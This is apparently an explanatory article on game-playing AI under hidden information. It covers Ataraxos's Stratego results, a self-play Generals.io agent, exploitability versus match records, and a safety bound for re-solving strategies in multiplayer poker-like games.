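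The guesses about hidden pieces rely on a fixed assumption that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. Taking only one step limits the harm if this assumption is wrong. Suppose a shooter in the two-harbour game fires at A with probability 2/3 and believes that the hider chooses A with probability 0.7. Under that belief, firing at A would score 0.7 on average and firing at B 0.6. Full re-solving would switch to always firing at A, which lowers the guaranteed average from 0.667 to 0. A single step might instead multiply the odds of firing at A by exp(0.1), which raises the probability from 0.667 to 0.689 and lowers the guaranteed average only to 0.623.

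Small steps also limit how much a program can gain. In the August 2026 Battleship tests, an update of this kind improved the blueprint only slightly, while longer training on the current situation helped much more. Both methods can make the program's strategy more exploitable in the worst case.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, had time to prepare between games, and received extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

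Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that its self-play took about 1/500 as much computation as DeepNash's and 1/30 as many games. They also used the same methods to build a version that beat three top players at Barrage Stratego, in which each side has eight pieces. Other versions outperformed earlier programs at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

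### Strong play without search

Generals.io is an online game in which players move armies at the same time, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the enemy's base, called the general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for a week on four graphics processors. The network learned only from wins and losses in games against its current self. The training method rewards some randomness, and the program doesn't search during play.

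The program was first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67, and the other by 32 to 18. One part of the network seems to keep something like a list of places where the enemy general might be, although nobody programmed it to. After the armies had met but before the general was visible, this part gave most weight to the correct three-by-three block of the map on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess.

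### Winning games and being hard to exploit

A program's record against people doesn't measure how exploitable it is, because exploitability depends on how the program does against the best possible opponent. Perolat and colleagues say that computing such an opponent is infeasible in Stratego. A match against a champion who can prepare between games is a harder test than single games against strangers, but the champion has little time to find a weakness in 20 games.

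Programs for games without hidden moves can have serious weaknesses too. Kubíček, Burch and Lisý report that an opponent built to exploit a network trained for Go beat it 97% of the time.

Losing an occasional game also does not show that a strategy is flawed. Zhang and Sandholm note that even a player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy in Fog of War chess should sometimes lose to an opponent who moves at random, because a lucky move can capture an undefended king. Obscuro, however, won all 1,000 of its games against such an opponent.

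### Three or more players

The gadget game's guarantee depends on having only two players, with opposed payoffs. With three players, a change can shift value between two of them while leaving the third's payoff the same. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which player 1 can do nothing or make a move that takes 1 point from player 2 and gives it to player 3. Player 2 can stay put or dodge. If player 2 dodges, player 2 loses nothing and player 3's gain comes from player 1 instead.

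Under the blueprint, player 1 leaves things as they are and player 2 stays put. Everyone gets 0, and nobody can gain by switching alone. Suppose re-solving makes player 1 choose the other move. Player 1 still gets 0, player 2 gets −1 and player 3 gets 1. Player 2 could now gain 1 by dodging, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium. But they would still pass a check of whether player 2 can do better than under the blueprint, because dodging only brings player 2 back to 0.

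Li and Huang measure this harm by the largest amount that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone, which they call the gap. They prove that after one player re-solves part of the game,

new gap ≤ old gap + A + T + M + ε.

A is what that player could have gained in this part of the game by replying better to the blueprint, and ε is how much of that gain the new strategy still misses. M is the total the other players could gain there over their blueprint payoffs if each replied as well as possible. T measures how much the sum of everyone's payoffs can change, and is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee. In the three-player example, M is 1 because player 3 gains a point, and the other three terms are zero.

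A program can calculate this limit after re-solving and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high. Li and Huang tested this check on small poker games, counting an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 of the ante, the compulsory bet at the start. With three players, the standard gadget game produced harmful updates 29% of the time in Kuhn poker and 2% of the time in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game. Switching to the best reply to the blueprint did harm 80% of the time in Kuhn and 12% in Leduc, and every time in Kuhn with four or six players. The check blocked every harmful update, and it allowed 41% of the gadget game's updates in three-player Kuhn and 86% in Leduc.

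The check requires a search to the end of the game, and extending it to searches that stop early is an open problem. It also covers only one player changing strategy at a time, so it does not protect against two opponents who change theirs together. Pluribus, a program that reached superhuman level at six-player hold'em in 2019, re-solved during play without such a guarantee.
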